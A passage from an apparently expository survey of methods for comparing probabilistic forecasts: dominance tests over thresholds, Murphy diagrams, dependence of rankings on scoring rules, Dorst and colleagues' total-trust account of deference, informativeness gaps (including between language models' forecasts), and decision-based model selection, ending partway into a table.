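The theory for the one-sided test also has a gap. Random swaps simulate two forecasts that are equally good in every period. If one forecast is instead better in booms and the other in recessions, and the two are equal on average, the test counts this predictable alternation as noise, which should only make it more cautious. For statistics that treat both forecasts alike, this extra caution follows from Anderson's inequality, a classical result about normal distributions. For the one-sided test, it depends on a version of the inequality that Ehm and Krüger state as a conjecture. They searched numerically for counterexamples and found none.

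In their simulations with 200 observations, the test rejected a true hypothesis about 5% of the time when the two forecasts were equally good, and less often when the first was better. The rejection rate rose steadily as the second forecast improved.

### Two other tests

*Murphy Diagrams* also swaps forecasts at random, but first runs an ordinary one-sided test at each of 50 thresholds. The swaps show how small the smallest of the 50 p-values would be by chance, and the test corrects for that. In its basic form, the test assumes that the score differences are independent over time. It is an open question whether swapping, which makes the forecasts interchangeable in every respect, adequately represents forecasts that merely have the same average score. It is also unclear whether the test keeps to its stated error rate when one forecast is strictly better at some thresholds.

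In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, Barendse and Patton (2020) allow for dependence over time. Their statistic is the largest lead at any threshold, usually measured in standard errors. To see how it varies by chance, they resample blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves short-run patterns. They assume that the data are stable over time, that dependence between distant periods fades quickly, and that each forecast uses a limited stretch of past data.

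Dependence between forecast errors matters in slow-moving series. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (2025) finds that a Bayesian time-series model has a better Murphy curve than a standard autoregressive one for all three of its indices, 24 months ahead. If an index stays high for a year, the twelve monthly errors are almost one error repeated, so the curves may rest on far fewer independent errors than there are months.

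Barendse and Patton's simulations also show how much the Bonferroni correction can reduce a test's power. They compared two models' forecasts of extreme losses on different mixes of 30 assets over 2,000 simulated days. As the number of mixes rose from 31 to 1,000, the Bonferroni test's chance of detecting the better model fell from 62% to 15%, while their own test's chance stayed at about 64%.

### What the tests found

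The first two rows of the table give results from Ehm and Krüger, and the rest give results from *Murphy Diagrams*. For recessions, which are yes-or-no events, the hypotheses concern whether one model outperforms another in every decision about the event. The Dow Jones row covers bets with fixed stakes on whether the return exceeds some level. The last four rows cover a class of scores that emphasize the average return on the worst 2.5% of days.

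| First forecast | Second forecast | Cases | p-value for "first outperforms second" | p-value for "second outperforms first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, US recessions | Model based on interest rates | 186 quarters | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Price swings within the day, Dow Jones | Size of the last daily return | 1,964 days | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| HEAVY, S&P 500 | Historical simulation | 2,420 days | 0.77 | 0.00 |
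| HEAVY, DAX | Historical simulation | 2,494 days | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| HEAVY, S&P 500 | GARCH | 2,420 days | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| HEAVY, DAX | GARCH | 2,494 days | 0.92 | 0.17 |

GARCH is a standard model in which volatility depends on past daily returns. HEAVY uses price movements within the day as well. Historical simulation takes the worst 2.5% of the past 1,500 daily returns and assumes that the next day will be like them.

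Regulators have traditionally checked such forecasts by counting how often the return falls below a limit that it should cross on 2.5% of days. Historical simulation does best on this measure, with returns below its limit on 2.9% of days for the S&P 500 and 2.5% for the DAX, compared with 4.2% and 3.7% for HEAVY. But for both indices, the test rejects the hypothesis that historical simulation outperforms HEAVY. Its limit is about right on average but adjusts slowly when markets become turbulent, so it gives little information about which days are dangerous.

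In a wind forecasting example from Ehm and colleagues, better information made forecasts more precise without making them less well calibrated. Two methods each predicted, two hours ahead, a limit that the wind speed should stay below 90% of the time. Over 5,136 hours at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, the speed stayed below the first method's limit 89.7% of the time and below the second's 90.9% of the time. The first method was more precise because its limit was lower, averaging 9.2 metres per second compared with 9.7 for the second. It also scored better in the Murphy diagram.

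### What a rejection shows

Rejecting the hypothesis that the interest-rate model outperforms the professional forecasters is evidence that, at some threshold, people do better using the forecasters' predictions than the model's. The test doesn't identify the threshold or the size of the gain. The separate confidence bands give some idea of where the threshold is, since they exclude zero at low thresholds, which matter to someone for whom a recession would be costly and precautions are cheap.

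A p-value of 0.99 for the reverse hypothesis means only that the record contains no sign of a violation. It doesn't prove that the professionals outperform the model, because a small violation would be hard to detect in 186 quarters, most of them without a recession.

Barendse and Patton run the test in both directions and distinguish four outcomes. If the test rejects only one hypothesis, they say that the forecast favored by the other dominates. If it rejects both, each forecast is better somewhere. If it rejects neither, the data don't show which is better. They describe this procedure as informative about dominance but not as a formal test of it.

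One of their own results shows why that caution matters. Using data from 1998 to 2017, they forecast the daily loss that each of 30 US industry portfolios should exceed on 5% of days. They compared forecasts from GARCH and from RiskMetrics, a simpler formula that gives recent days more weight. For the transportation portfolio, the test rejected the hypothesis that GARCH outperforms RiskMetrics (p-value about 0.04) but not the reverse (0.24). By their rule, RiskMetrics dominates. Yet their Murphy diagram shows GARCH clearly ahead at thresholds near −1%, with a confidence interval far from zero, and RiskMetrics ahead near −2%, so the curves probably cross.

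The test may have missed GARCH's lead because, in this application, the statistic is the largest lead in raw units. Barendse and Patton don't divide each lead by its standard error here because the standard error is zero at some thresholds. Without that scaling, larger random gaps at other thresholds can hide a small but precisely estimated lead.

RiskMetrics dominated in three of the 30 portfolios and GARCH in two, and the test found no difference in the other 25. If the models were equally good everywhere, 60 tests at the 5% level would produce about three rejections by chance, so five rejections are weak evidence of a difference. By contrast, GARCH dominated a simple 250-day historical quantile in all 30 portfolios.

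Checking every threshold also makes real differences harder to find. In simulations where GARCH was the true model, the test detected its advantage over RiskMetrics in about 15% of data sets of 2,000 days. A test based on one standard scoring rule detected it in 49%.

A model's advantage can also fade over time. In a related comparison on the same portfolios, RiskMetrics outperformed a more elaborate model in the first ten years (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference was not significant in the second ten.

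No finite record can prove outperformance, because the true lead could always be slightly negative at a price where the models nearly tie. But a record can be used to limit how far a model might trail. Resampling gives a confidence band for the true lead at all prices at once. Suppose the band shows A trailing B by at most one cent on any ticket. Every decision about a yes-or-no event splits into tickets, so A's user trails by at most two cents in any decision where each action's payoff differs by at most a dollar between the two outcomes. For most purposes, this limit is more useful than a test result of "not rejected".

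### Why the scoring rule changes the ranking

Many comparisons skip the thresholds and report a single average score, such as the squared error. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that one score is enough when both models are correctly specified, their coefficients contain no estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. The forecast with the lower squared error then does at least as well under every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts of the mean. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule.

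To show this, Patton uses a family of scoring rules with one adjustable number, a. In Ehm and colleagues' terms, the rule gives threshold θ a weight proportional to e^(aθ). When a = 0, all thresholds count equally and the rule is the squared error. The weight shifts toward high thresholds when a is positive and toward low ones when a is negative.

| Forecasts compared | Condition that fails | Better by squared error | When the other does better |
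|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value; average of the latest two | correct models | latest value | a far from 0 in either direction |
| Models with two lags and with five, each fitted to 36 observations | no estimation error | five lags | a above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Latest value; five-lag model fitted to 100 observations | correct models and no estimation error | latest value | a above 0.5 or below −0.5 |

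In all three rows, the outcome depends on its last five values. The third row resembles slow-moving series such as US inflation or bond yields. There, repeating the latest value beats the correct model by squared error, because the correct model's coefficients have to be estimated from 100 observations. The correct model does better under rules that emphasize extreme thresholds, probably because a series tends to drift back towards its average after an extreme value, and repeating the latest value doesn't account for this.

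Patton's example for the remaining condition has two forecasters with different information. One sees a signal that raises the outcome by 1 half of the time and lowers it by 1 the other half. The other sees only whether there is a crisis, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information correctly, so both are calibrated.

Which of the two forecasters is better depends on the decision. Suppose an investor can buy the outcome at a price of 0. Using the first forecaster, the investor buys when the forecast is 0.75 and declines when it is −1.25, for an average gain of 0.375. The crisis forecaster predicts 0 in normal times and −5 in a crisis, so its forecasts never justify buying. Now suppose an insurer is paid a premium of 2 to take on the outcome. Using the first forecaster, the insurer always accepts, for an average gain of 1.75. Using the crisis forecaster,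 the insurer accepts except in a crisis, for an average gain of 1.90.

Patton then compares forecasts of US inflation a year ahead, from 1982 to 2016. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those of the professional survey, which narrowly beat those of the Michigan consumers. The consumers beat the professionals when a exceeds 0.5, in line with the Murphy diagram of the same two surveys, and the professionals beat the Federal Reserve staff when a is below −0.2. Among individual professionals, forecaster 510 beats forecaster 506 under every rule Patton tried, but the ranking of forecasters 20 and 506 changes at about a = 0. None of the differences between the three sets of forecasts is statistically significant, so these reversals illustrate how a ranking can depend on the scoring rule but don't establish who forecasts better.

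The scoring rule also affects the fitted model. In another example, a forecaster fits a straight line to an outcome that is the square of a normally distributed variable x plus noise. If x has a mean and variance of 1, the best line is 2x by squared error, 0.75 + x at a = −0.5, and 4x − 3 at a = 0.25. The flatter line suits users with low thresholds, and the steeper line suits users with high thresholds. If the model were correctly specified, the choice of a would make no difference in a large sample.

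Patton concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should announce the exact scoring rule in advance, so that forecasters can fit their models to it. Ehm and colleagues agree that this is best practice when forecasters are paid for performance. But they note that a national weather service can't do this, because its forecasts have many users with different costs, which may be unknown or confidential. They recommend the Murphy diagram for such forecasts.

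Insurers face a similar problem, because they set many premiums and don't always know which errors will cost them most. *Varying risk exposure in auto insurance* (2026) uses Murphy diagrams to compare premium formulas without choosing a scoring rule. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses Lorenz curves to compare calibrated forecasts. These curves show what share of the total forecast amount comes from the cases with the lowest forecasts. If one calibrated forecast's curve is never above another's, the first forecast outperforms the second in all decisions that depend only on the mean. The paper calls pairs of curves that don't cross "very rare in practice". For curves that cross once, it proves a weaker ranking that holds for a smaller class of scoring rules.

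## Comparing a model with one's own judgement when the truth is unknown

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model may have no record of its forecasts, or one too short to judge it by. They can still use their own beliefs in place of the true distribution to compare the payoff they expect from acting on the model's forecast with the payoff they expect from acting on their current opinion. If they expect the forecast to do at least as well in every decision problem, they can rely on the model for a decision without first working out the payoffs involved.

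### A single yes-or-no question

Suppose a person believes it will rain tomorrow with probability m. The model will issue a forecast q, which the person hasn't seen yet. The person has beliefs about which forecasts are likely and how often rain follows each, and all the averages below use those beliefs.

The person's present opinion works like a constant forecast of m, so the model has to outperform that constant, and it is enough to compare the two at every ticket price t. At prices of m or more, the person declines the ticket and gains nothing, so the model's user must not lose on the tickets they buy. At prices below m, the person always buys, so the model's user must not miss a gain on the tickets they skip. With Y equal to 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, this means

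E[Y | q > t] ≥ t for every t at or above m, and

E[Y | q ≤ t] ≤ t for every t below m,

wherever such forecasts can occur at all.

For example, suppose the person expects the model to forecast 0.25 on half of all days, 0.75 on a quarter and 0.95 on a quarter. They believe it rains on 20%, 70% and 100% of those days respectively. Their own probability of rain is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.525.

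| Ticket price | Forecasts to check | Rain after those forecasts | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 to $0.525 | 0.25 | 20% | no more than the price: met |
| $0.525 to $0.75 | 0.75 and 0.95 | 85% | no less than the price: met |
| $0.75 to $0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | no less than the price: met |

The model's user always buys below 25 cents and never buys at 95 cents or more, just like the person, so the model passes at every price, even though the person thinks it is overconfident when it forecasts 0.75. At a price of 72 cents, the person expects the model's user to lose 2 cents on average after a forecast of 0.75 and gain 28 cents after a forecast of 0.95. Each forecast occurs on a quarter of days, so the user gains 6.5 cents a day on average.

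The model would still pass if its forecast of 0.75 were much less accurate. If it rained on only half of those days, it would have rained on 75% of the days with either of the two higher forecasts, which is just enough. The most extreme forecasts have no such margin for error. If it rained on 94% of the days with a forecast of 0.95, the model's user would lose an average of half a cent on each 94.5-cent ticket, and gains from other forecasts could not make up for it because no other forecast leads to a purchase at that price.

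### Total trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to any number of outcomes. Its "expert" can be anything whose opinions a person might adopt, such as a better-informed friend, a forecasting system, the objective chances or the person's own evidence. The paper proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert make any decision for you, using the expert's probabilities and your own payoffs. It compares this to giving someone power of attorney.

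Write π for the person's probabilities. Let X be any quantity that depends on how things turn out, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and let e(X) be the expert's estimate of it, which the person doesn't know. The person *totally trusts* the expert if

E_π[X | e(X) ≥ t] ≥ t for every X and every t for which the condition can hold.

If the person learned that the expert expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, they would expect at least 10 millimetres too. Since X can be any quantity, the principle also applies to −X, so if they learned that the expert expects at most 10 millimetres, they would expect at most 10 millimetres too.

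Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, a person totally trusts an expert if and only if, in every decision problem, the person expects at least as high a payoff from letting the expert choose as from any action the person could choose now.

One direction is simple. Suppose total trust fails, so for some X and t, the person estimates X at less than t, given that e(X) is at least t. Now suppose the choice is between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. The expert takes X exactly when e(X) is at least t. If the payment is close enough to t, the person expects X to be worth less than the payment in those cases, and so would rather always take the payment than let the expert choose.

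For the other direction, suppose that the person totally trusts the expert but, in some decision problem, expects more from an action b than from whatever the expert will choose. Let the *advantage* of an action be its payoff minus the payoff of the expert's choice. The person expects b to have a positive advantage, so under total trust some possible version of the expert must expect that too. Let M be the highest advantage that any version the person considers possible expects from any action, and let a be that action. M is then positive. Any version that expects a to have an advantage of M must itself choose a, since otherwise it would expect an even higher advantage from the action it does choose. But when the expert chooses a, the advantage of a is zero. So if the person learned that the expert's estimate of this advantage is at least M, the person's own estimate would be zero, whereas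 total trust requires it to be at least M. This argument ignores ties, which Dorst and colleagues handle with a good deal more work.

The principle has to cover all quantities, because covering only the probabilities of events is not enough. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer. A person gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. Depending on which is true, the expert's probabilities are (45%, 10%, 45%), (15%, 70%, 15%) or (30%, 10%, 60%). The person passes the test for every event, and even for every conditional probability. Suppose a bet pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert is certain to accept it, because its expected payoff is positive under all three opinions, but the person expects to lose 0.26 on it.

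### Experts who are unsure of themselves

The oldest rule for deferring to an expert is to match their probability. Gallow distinguishes two versions of this rule in *Local and global deference*. In the local version, if the expert's probability for an event is n, yours should be n. In the global version, you adopt all of the expert's probabilities once you learn them. Philosophers call rules of this kind Reflection principles.

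Matching fails when the expert is *modest*, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose either Ana or Ben is the best-informed person in the room, and you want to defer to whichever it is. Ana is 90% sure that it's her, and Ben is 80% sure that it's him. If you learned that the expert's opinions are Ana's, you would be certain that Ana is the expert. But matching would require you to be only 90% sure, because that is how sure Ana is. No coherent set of probabilities can do both, so anyone who uses matching must be certain that the expert isn't modest.

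The usual fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Ana would then be certain too, and the contradiction disappears. But this rule doesn't constrain the opinions the expert actually holds. Suppose Ana and Ben each give themselves only a 20% chance of being the expert. You still satisfy New Reflection, because either of them would become certain on learning the truth. If you let the expert bet one dollar on who the expert is, though, you are sure to lose, because Ana would bet on Ben and Ben on Ana.

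Total trust excludes this pair and allows the first one. In the first case, if you think Ana and Ben are equally likely to be the expert, whoever it is will be closer to the truth than you are. This holds for any probability you give Ana from 20% to 90%, the two values the expert might give. At 95%, you would want to pay 92 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Ana is the expert, but neither of them would buy it for you.

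Dorst and colleagues also work out when a modest expert deserves total trust. First, your opinions must be an average of those the expert might hold. Second, each possible expert's opinions must be an average of what they would believe on learning that they are the expert and the opinions of the others they think might be the expert.

A small change can violate the last condition. Add Carla to the room, and suppose that you think all three equally likely to be the expert. They give these probabilities:

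| | Ana is the expert | Ben is the expert | Carla is the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's view | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ben's view | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Carla's view | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Ben thinks Ana is three times as likely as Carla to be the expert, but Ana thinks she is only twice as likely. No average of Ana's and Carla's opinions puts Ana that far ahead of Carla. You can therefore construct a bet that only Ben would accept. It pays $5 if the expert is Ana, but loses $1 if it is Ben and $10 if it is Carla, and Ben expects to gain 12.5 cents from it. If you let the expert decide, you would take the bet only when the expert is Ben, and you would then lose $1. If Ben's probabilities were instead 31.25% for Ana, 50% for himself and 18.75% for Carla, he would decline the bet, and you could let the expert make every decision.

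Objective chances may be modest too. On some philosophical accounts, the chances depend on the overall pattern of events, so today's chances can leave open a future that would have made them different. In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) defends a trust principle that lets people defer to such chances. Many of these accounts rest on Humean Supervenience, the thesis that particular facts fix the laws of nature. In *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, Levinstein and Spencer argue that trust principles are still too strong for this thesis.

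### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

People often say they let an expert decide because the expert is more likely to be right. Dorst and colleagues prove a related result about total trust. For any quantity X, a person totally trusts the expert about X if and only if they expect the expert's estimate to score at least as well as their own under every proper scoring rule for estimates of X.

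As with yes-or-no events, every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from investing at each price t. Total trust about X means that the expert's investments in X do at least as well as the person's at each price, and therefore under any weighting. If trust fails over some range of prices, the person will do better under a proper score that puts nearly all its weight on that range.

A better expected score under one popular rule, the Brier score, isn't enough to justify leaving decisions to an expert. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, a person gives three states probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. The expert agrees with the person in the third state, but in the other two gives the first state 90% and the second 10%. The person expects the expert's Brier score to be at least as good as their own for every event. But on learning that the expert gives the first state at least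 90%, the person would give it only 80%. The expert would then pay 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in the first state, while the person would value it at 80 cents.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari, 2023) gives a shorter proof that covers a person's whole set of probabilities at once. It uses a measure by Jason Konek that adds up, over every possible gamble, the money someone with those probabilities would lose by wrongly accepting or miss out on by wrongly refusing. The expert's and the person's expected scores differ only because of gambles that one would accept and the other refuse. Total trust implies that, on each of these gambles, the person expects the expert's choice to do at least as well as their own.

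### Trusting an expert about one subject

People usually defer to an expert about some questions and not others. The model in the rain example passes for decisions that depend only on whether it rains, but not for every decision. For example, a ticket might cost 72 cents and pay a dollar if it rains, but be void, with the money returned, unless the model's forecast is 0.75. Someone using the model would buy the ticket and lose 2 cents on average whenever it is valid.

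When decisions may depend on the forecast itself, each forecast must be reliable individually. Therefore, if an expert is certain of their own opinions, total trust about everything is equivalent to matching, and the person must regard the expert as calibrated. Total trust about a limited subject is weaker than matching, even for such an expert.

Dorst and colleagues conjecture that the link between trust and decisions also holds for individual questions, so that if you totally trust an expert about every quantity that depends only on the answer to a question, you would let the expert make every decision that depends only on that answer. This is true for yes-or-no questions, because every such decision splits into tickets, but it is false for questions with three answers.

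Suppose you think the three results of a football match are equally likely. In half of all matches, a model correctly rules out one result and gives the other two 50% each. In the other half, it gives one result 34% and the others 33% each, but you believe the favoured result happens only 10% of the time in these matches and each of the others 45%. The ruled-out result and the favoured result are each equally likely to be any of the three.

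You totally trust this model about every bet on the result. To see why, let a bet's three payoffs add up to −c, with c at least zero, so that you wouldn't expect to gain from it yourself. In the nearly even matches, the model's user accepts the bet only if the favoured result pays at least 33c. Let D be the total payoff of the one or two results that pay that much. Six times the user's average loss in these matches is at most 0.35D + 0.9c, and six times the average gain in the matches with a ruled-out result is at least 0.5D − 0.5c. Since D is at least 33c, the gain is larger. For bets that you would accept, the same calculation with the signs reversed shows that the user doesn't miss a gain on average by declining.

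But suppose you must guess the result. Someone who follows the model is right in 50% of the matches with a ruled-out result and 10% of the others, or 30% overall. If you always guess a home win, you are right a third of the time. It is therefore better to make this guess yourself, even though the accuracy theorem implies that you expect the model's estimate of every bet's payoff to be at least as accurate as yours under every proper scoring rule.

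### When one's own beliefs are wrong

Total trust depends on the person's beliefs, which may be no better than the model. If it rained on only 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.95, someone who let the model decide would lose 10 cents on average on every 90-cent ticket it led them to buy, and would have lost nothing by relying on their own judgement. Two people can also disagree about the same model. Someone who thinks that forecasts of 0.95 come true 90% of the time shouldn't let the model decide whether to buy 92-cent tickets.

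This is a serious limit, but a person who doesn't know the truth has to rely on some beliefs to choose between the model and their own opinion. Total trust at least identifies which beliefs matter. In the rain example, the person can be wrong about the three rates as long as they are right that it rains on at most 25% of the days with the lowest forecast, at least 95% of those with the highest, and at least 75% of the days with either of the two higher forecasts. A record of past forecasts is direct evidence about all three bounds.

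### Using the forecast as evidence

Total trust compares handing over a decision with keeping one's present opinion. People can often do better by looking at the forecast and then making up their own minds. In the rain example, a person who sees a forecast of 0.75 would give rain a probability of 0.7, and after 0.95 they would be certain of it. They expect these average gains from a ticket on rain:

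| Price | Keeping the present opinion | Acting on the model | Deciding after seeing the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.22 | 30.5¢ | 30.5¢ | 31.5¢ |
| $0.40 | 12.5¢ | 22.5¢ | 22.5¢ |
| $0.60 | 0¢ | 12.5¢ | 12.5¢ |
| $0.72 | 0¢ | 6.5¢ | 7¢ |
| $0.97 | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0.75¢ |

The last column is never lower than the others, because a person who updates correctly can always do what the forecast recommends. So total trust is no reason to follow a forecast blindly once it has arrived. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that deference to AI systems that outperform human experts should be based on a person's total evidence, and warns that blind deference could lead people to rely too much on systems with hidden errors.

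Handing the decision to the model still makes sense for someone who has to commit in advance, for example by giving a broker standing instructions. It can also be safer for people who update their beliefs badly. Someone who took a forecast of 0.75 to mean 85% would buy tickets at 80 cents and lose an average of 10 cents on each, while someone who took the forecast at face value would decline them.

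Present opinion is the wrong benchmark for anyone who will learn more before they have to choose. Suppose that after looking at the morning sky, the person will give rain a probability of either 90% or 15%, with equal chance, and that these judgements are calibrated. Their average is still 52.5%. At a price of 60 cents, the person expects to gain 15 cents by waiting for the morning and 12.5 cents by acting on the model. At 92 cents, they expect to gain nothing by waiting and 2 cents by acting on the model. The model therefore outperforms the person's present opinion at both prices, but outperforms their morning opinion only at 92 cents.

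## Choosing when neither model outperforms the other

Most pairs of wrong models can't be ranked across all decisions, because a model that trails at even one ticket price doesn't outperform the other. People who still have to choose between them can use other methods, but each requires something that outperformance doesn't, such as a limit on the stakes, knowledge of the users' thresholds or of the exact decision, or a list of possible truths.

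### The largest advantage either model can have

If each model is better for some decisions, it helps to know by how much. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* defines the *informativeness gap* of model A over model B as the largest lead in payoff that A's user can have over B's in any decision about a yes-or-no event, within a limit on the stakes:

gap(A, B) = the largest V(A) − V(B) over all problems in which |u(a, 1) − u(a, 0)| ≤ 1 for every action a.

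The limit restricts only how much each action's payoff depends on the outcome, so the definition still allows an action that pays a thousand dollars whatever happens.

Splitting decisions into tickets makes the gap easy to calculate. Under this limit, the line for each action's expected payoff has a slope between −1 and 1. The number of tickets at each threshold is the increase in slope there, so a whole decision contains at most two tickets. No lead can therefore exceed twice the largest lead on a single ticket. Someone who must either buy or sell a ticket at a given price faces a decision worth exactly two tickets, so the limit can be reached:

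gap(A, B) = 2 × the largest G_A(t) − G_B(t) over all prices t.

The two models from the discussion of calibration each sort cases into two equally common groups. Model A is calibrated and forecasts 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other. Model B forecasts 0.95 and 0.05 for groups with true frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. B's largest lead over A on a ticket is 10 cents, at prices from 40 to 60 cents. A's largest lead over B is 7.5 cents, at a price of 5 cents. The gap of B over A is therefore 20 cents, and the gap of A over B is 15 cents.

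The gap multiplied by the largest amount that any action's payoff varies between the two outcomes is the most a person can lose by using one model instead of the other. The umbrella commuter's payoff from leaving the umbrella at home varies by 4, so using A instead of B can lose the commuter at most 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 a day. The actual loss is 0.10, because B's lead at the commuter's threshold of one quarter is only 2.5 cents per ticket. The gap gives the worst case when people's thresholds are unknown, but it can greatly overstate the difference for a particular person.

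Two measures of calibration are special cases of the gap. The *calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the gap of a model's recalibrated version over the model. *U-calibration*, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the recalibrated version with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. Both equal 15 cents for model B. When tickets cost 5 cents, B's user skips tickets worth 20 cents in half of all cases, while users of the recalibrated version or the constant forecast buy them.

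The most common measure of miscalibration, the *expected calibration error*, is the average distance between a model's forecasts and the true frequencies, which is 0.15 for B. The calibration decision loss is at most twice this error. A similar bound for two models adds their calibration errors to the gap they would have if both were calibrated and gave the same forecasts as now. For B over A, the bound is $0.35 + $0.15 = $0.50, much more than the true gap of 20 cents, so it is safer to calculate the gap directly.

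The payoff gap between two models can jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. Suppose an event happens half the time and one model always forecasts 0.5. Another model forecasts 0.49 whenever the event is about to happen and 0.51 whenever it isn't. The forecasts differ by only a hundredth, but someone who uses the second model to bet at even odds always loses, and the gap between the models is 51 cents. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* proves that any measure that is small exactly when the gap is small can also jump this way. A measure that changes smoothly with the forecasts must therefore miss some large differences in payoff.

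### Gaps between language models

The same paper measured gaps between four language models released in 2024 and 2025, which gave probabilities for ten kinds of event involving rain or the price of Bitcoin. Comparing each pair of models on each kind of event gave 60 comparisons. One model was rarely at least as good as the other at every threshold. But the smaller of the two gaps was at most 5 cents in more than 80% of the comparisons and at most 10 cents in nearly all of them. Someone willing to lose up to 10 cents in the worst decision could therefore rank nearly every pair. The larger gap was above 10 cents in nearly 60% of the comparisons, so the choice of model mattered.

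In one comparison of rain forecasts, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but a slightly worse calibration error (0.365 against 0.358). Gemini's largest payoff advantage over Qwen was 21.5 cents, at a decision threshold of 0.65, while Qwen's largest advantage over Gemini was 8.2 cents, at a threshold of 0.23. The researchers therefore preferred Gemini. That makes sense for someone who doesn't know which decisions lie ahead, because choosing Gemini can cost them at most 8.2 cents, compared with 21.5 for Qwen. Qwen is still the better choice for someone who acts when the chance of rain exceeds 23%.

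These figures are estimates, and the estimated gap tends to be too large because it is twice the largest of many noisy leads in the record. Even if two models were equally good, each would seem to have an advantage over the other. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many cases.

The researchers also checked whether standard recalibration methods help users. They fitted six methods on 45% of each data set and tested them on the rest. In nearly half of the combinations of model and event, *temperature scaling* lowered the payoff of at least one decision by more than 5 cents compared with the original forecasts. Temperature scaling corrects every forecast by multiplying its log-odds by the same number. Grouping forecasts into bins did the same harm in about 30% of combinations. A method that first fits a curve and then groups the results did best. Adding the gap to the quantity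 that temperature scaling minimizes reduced the harm.

### Using only the thresholds that matter

If everyone who will use a forecast has a threshold in a known range, only that part of the Murphy diagram matters. Model B does at least as well as A at every price between 20 and 80 cents, so B is the better choice for every user in that range, including those with several actions. This choice depends on the range being correct, since a user with a threshold of 5% loses 7.5 cents per ticket by using B instead of A.

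Someone who only chooses between two actions can also switch between the models, using B for thresholds between 20% and 80% and A otherwise. This does at least as well as either model at every threshold. With other pairs of models, however, switching could produce contradictory advice, such as buying a ticket at 50 cents but not at 10. Someone with three or more actions would then have no single action that matches the advice.

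If the two models' curves cross inside the range, users can weight the thresholds by how often they expect to face them. B beats A by an average of 2.9 cents a ticket if all prices are equally common, but A beats B by an average of 2 cents if prices are spread evenly between 75 cents and a dollar. Choosing weights amounts to choosing a scoring rule, since every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum over thresholds. Users who pick a familiar rule are therefore also accepting the weights built into it.

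The rule also affects comparisons of forecasts for quantities. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 20% from one with standard deviation 10. One model is the narrow normal distribution alone. The other has heavy tails but is centred on 3, far from most of the data.

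The heavy-tailed model has a much better average log score, about −4 against −11, because the narrow model gives extreme observations almost no probability. Choi and colleagues use a family of scores that limit the influence of such observations. One of these scores is the density at the observed value minus half the integral of the squared density. On this score the narrow model does better, with about 0.09 against −0.06. A reinsurer who pays for extreme events has reason to prefer the heavy-tailed model, while someone whose decisions depend on typical values should prefer the narrow one.

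Choi and colleagues show that when both models are wrong, their method eventually selects the one closer to the truth, as measured by the chosen score. More data therefore can't settle which score to use.

### Choosing a model for one known decision

Someone with a single decision can compare models by the payoffs of the actions they recommend. *Decision-based model selection* (den Boer and Sierag, 2021) shows how much can go wrong when models are compared in other ways. Suppose launching a product costs 107.5 and brings in 100 on average, so the launch isn't worthwhile. One model estimates the revenue from data, with a standard error of 100. The other assumes there will be no revenue.

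The estimate from data is closer to the truth about two times in three. Someone who always used whichever model was closer would launch whenever the estimate fell between 107.5 and 200, which happens 31% of the time, and would lose 2.3 on average. Someone who used the crude model would never launch and would lose nothing. With revenue of 10,000, a cost of 10,075 and a standard error of 10,000, the average loss from using the closer model rises to about 25, and it can grow without limit as these amounts increase.

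den Boer and Sierag's method is for a decision maker with a flexible model, which they assume is correct, and one or more simpler models. Each model is fitted to the data and recommends an action. The flexible model can't simply judge the recommendations, because its own would always come out best. The method instead works as follows:

1. Use the fitted flexible model to simulate a new data set of the same size, with the same past actions.
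2. Fit the flexible model again to the simulated data.
3. Calculate the expected payoff of each recommended action under the refitted model, and take the action with the highest.

If the flexible model's estimates are precise, the refitted version will be close to the original, and the original's recommendation will usually perform best. If they are imprecise, a simpler model's recommendation may perform better. Under some conditions, the payoff lost by not picking the best available model shrinks to zero as the data grow.

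The method tends to keep the flexible model. In one example, the best action equals an unknown number θ, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and θ. The flexible model estimates θ with variance v, so its average loss is v. The simple model assumes a fixed value. Even if that value is exactly right, the method picks the simple model only 35% of the time, because the refitted estimate has to move more than halfway from the original estimate to the simple model's value. The method's average loss is then 0.77v, compared with zero for always using the simple model.

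den Boer and Sierag tested the method on simulated shops that choose which of ten products to offer. The flexible model has a separate purchase probability for every product in every possible selection, 5,120 numbers in all. The simple one, a multinomial logit model, has one number per product. The table gives the average revenue per customer. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) rewards fit and penalizes the number of parameters, while cross-validation checks predictions of revenue on data held back from the fitting.

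| Customers' true behaviour | Past customers | Flexible model | Simple model | Decision-based choice | AIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
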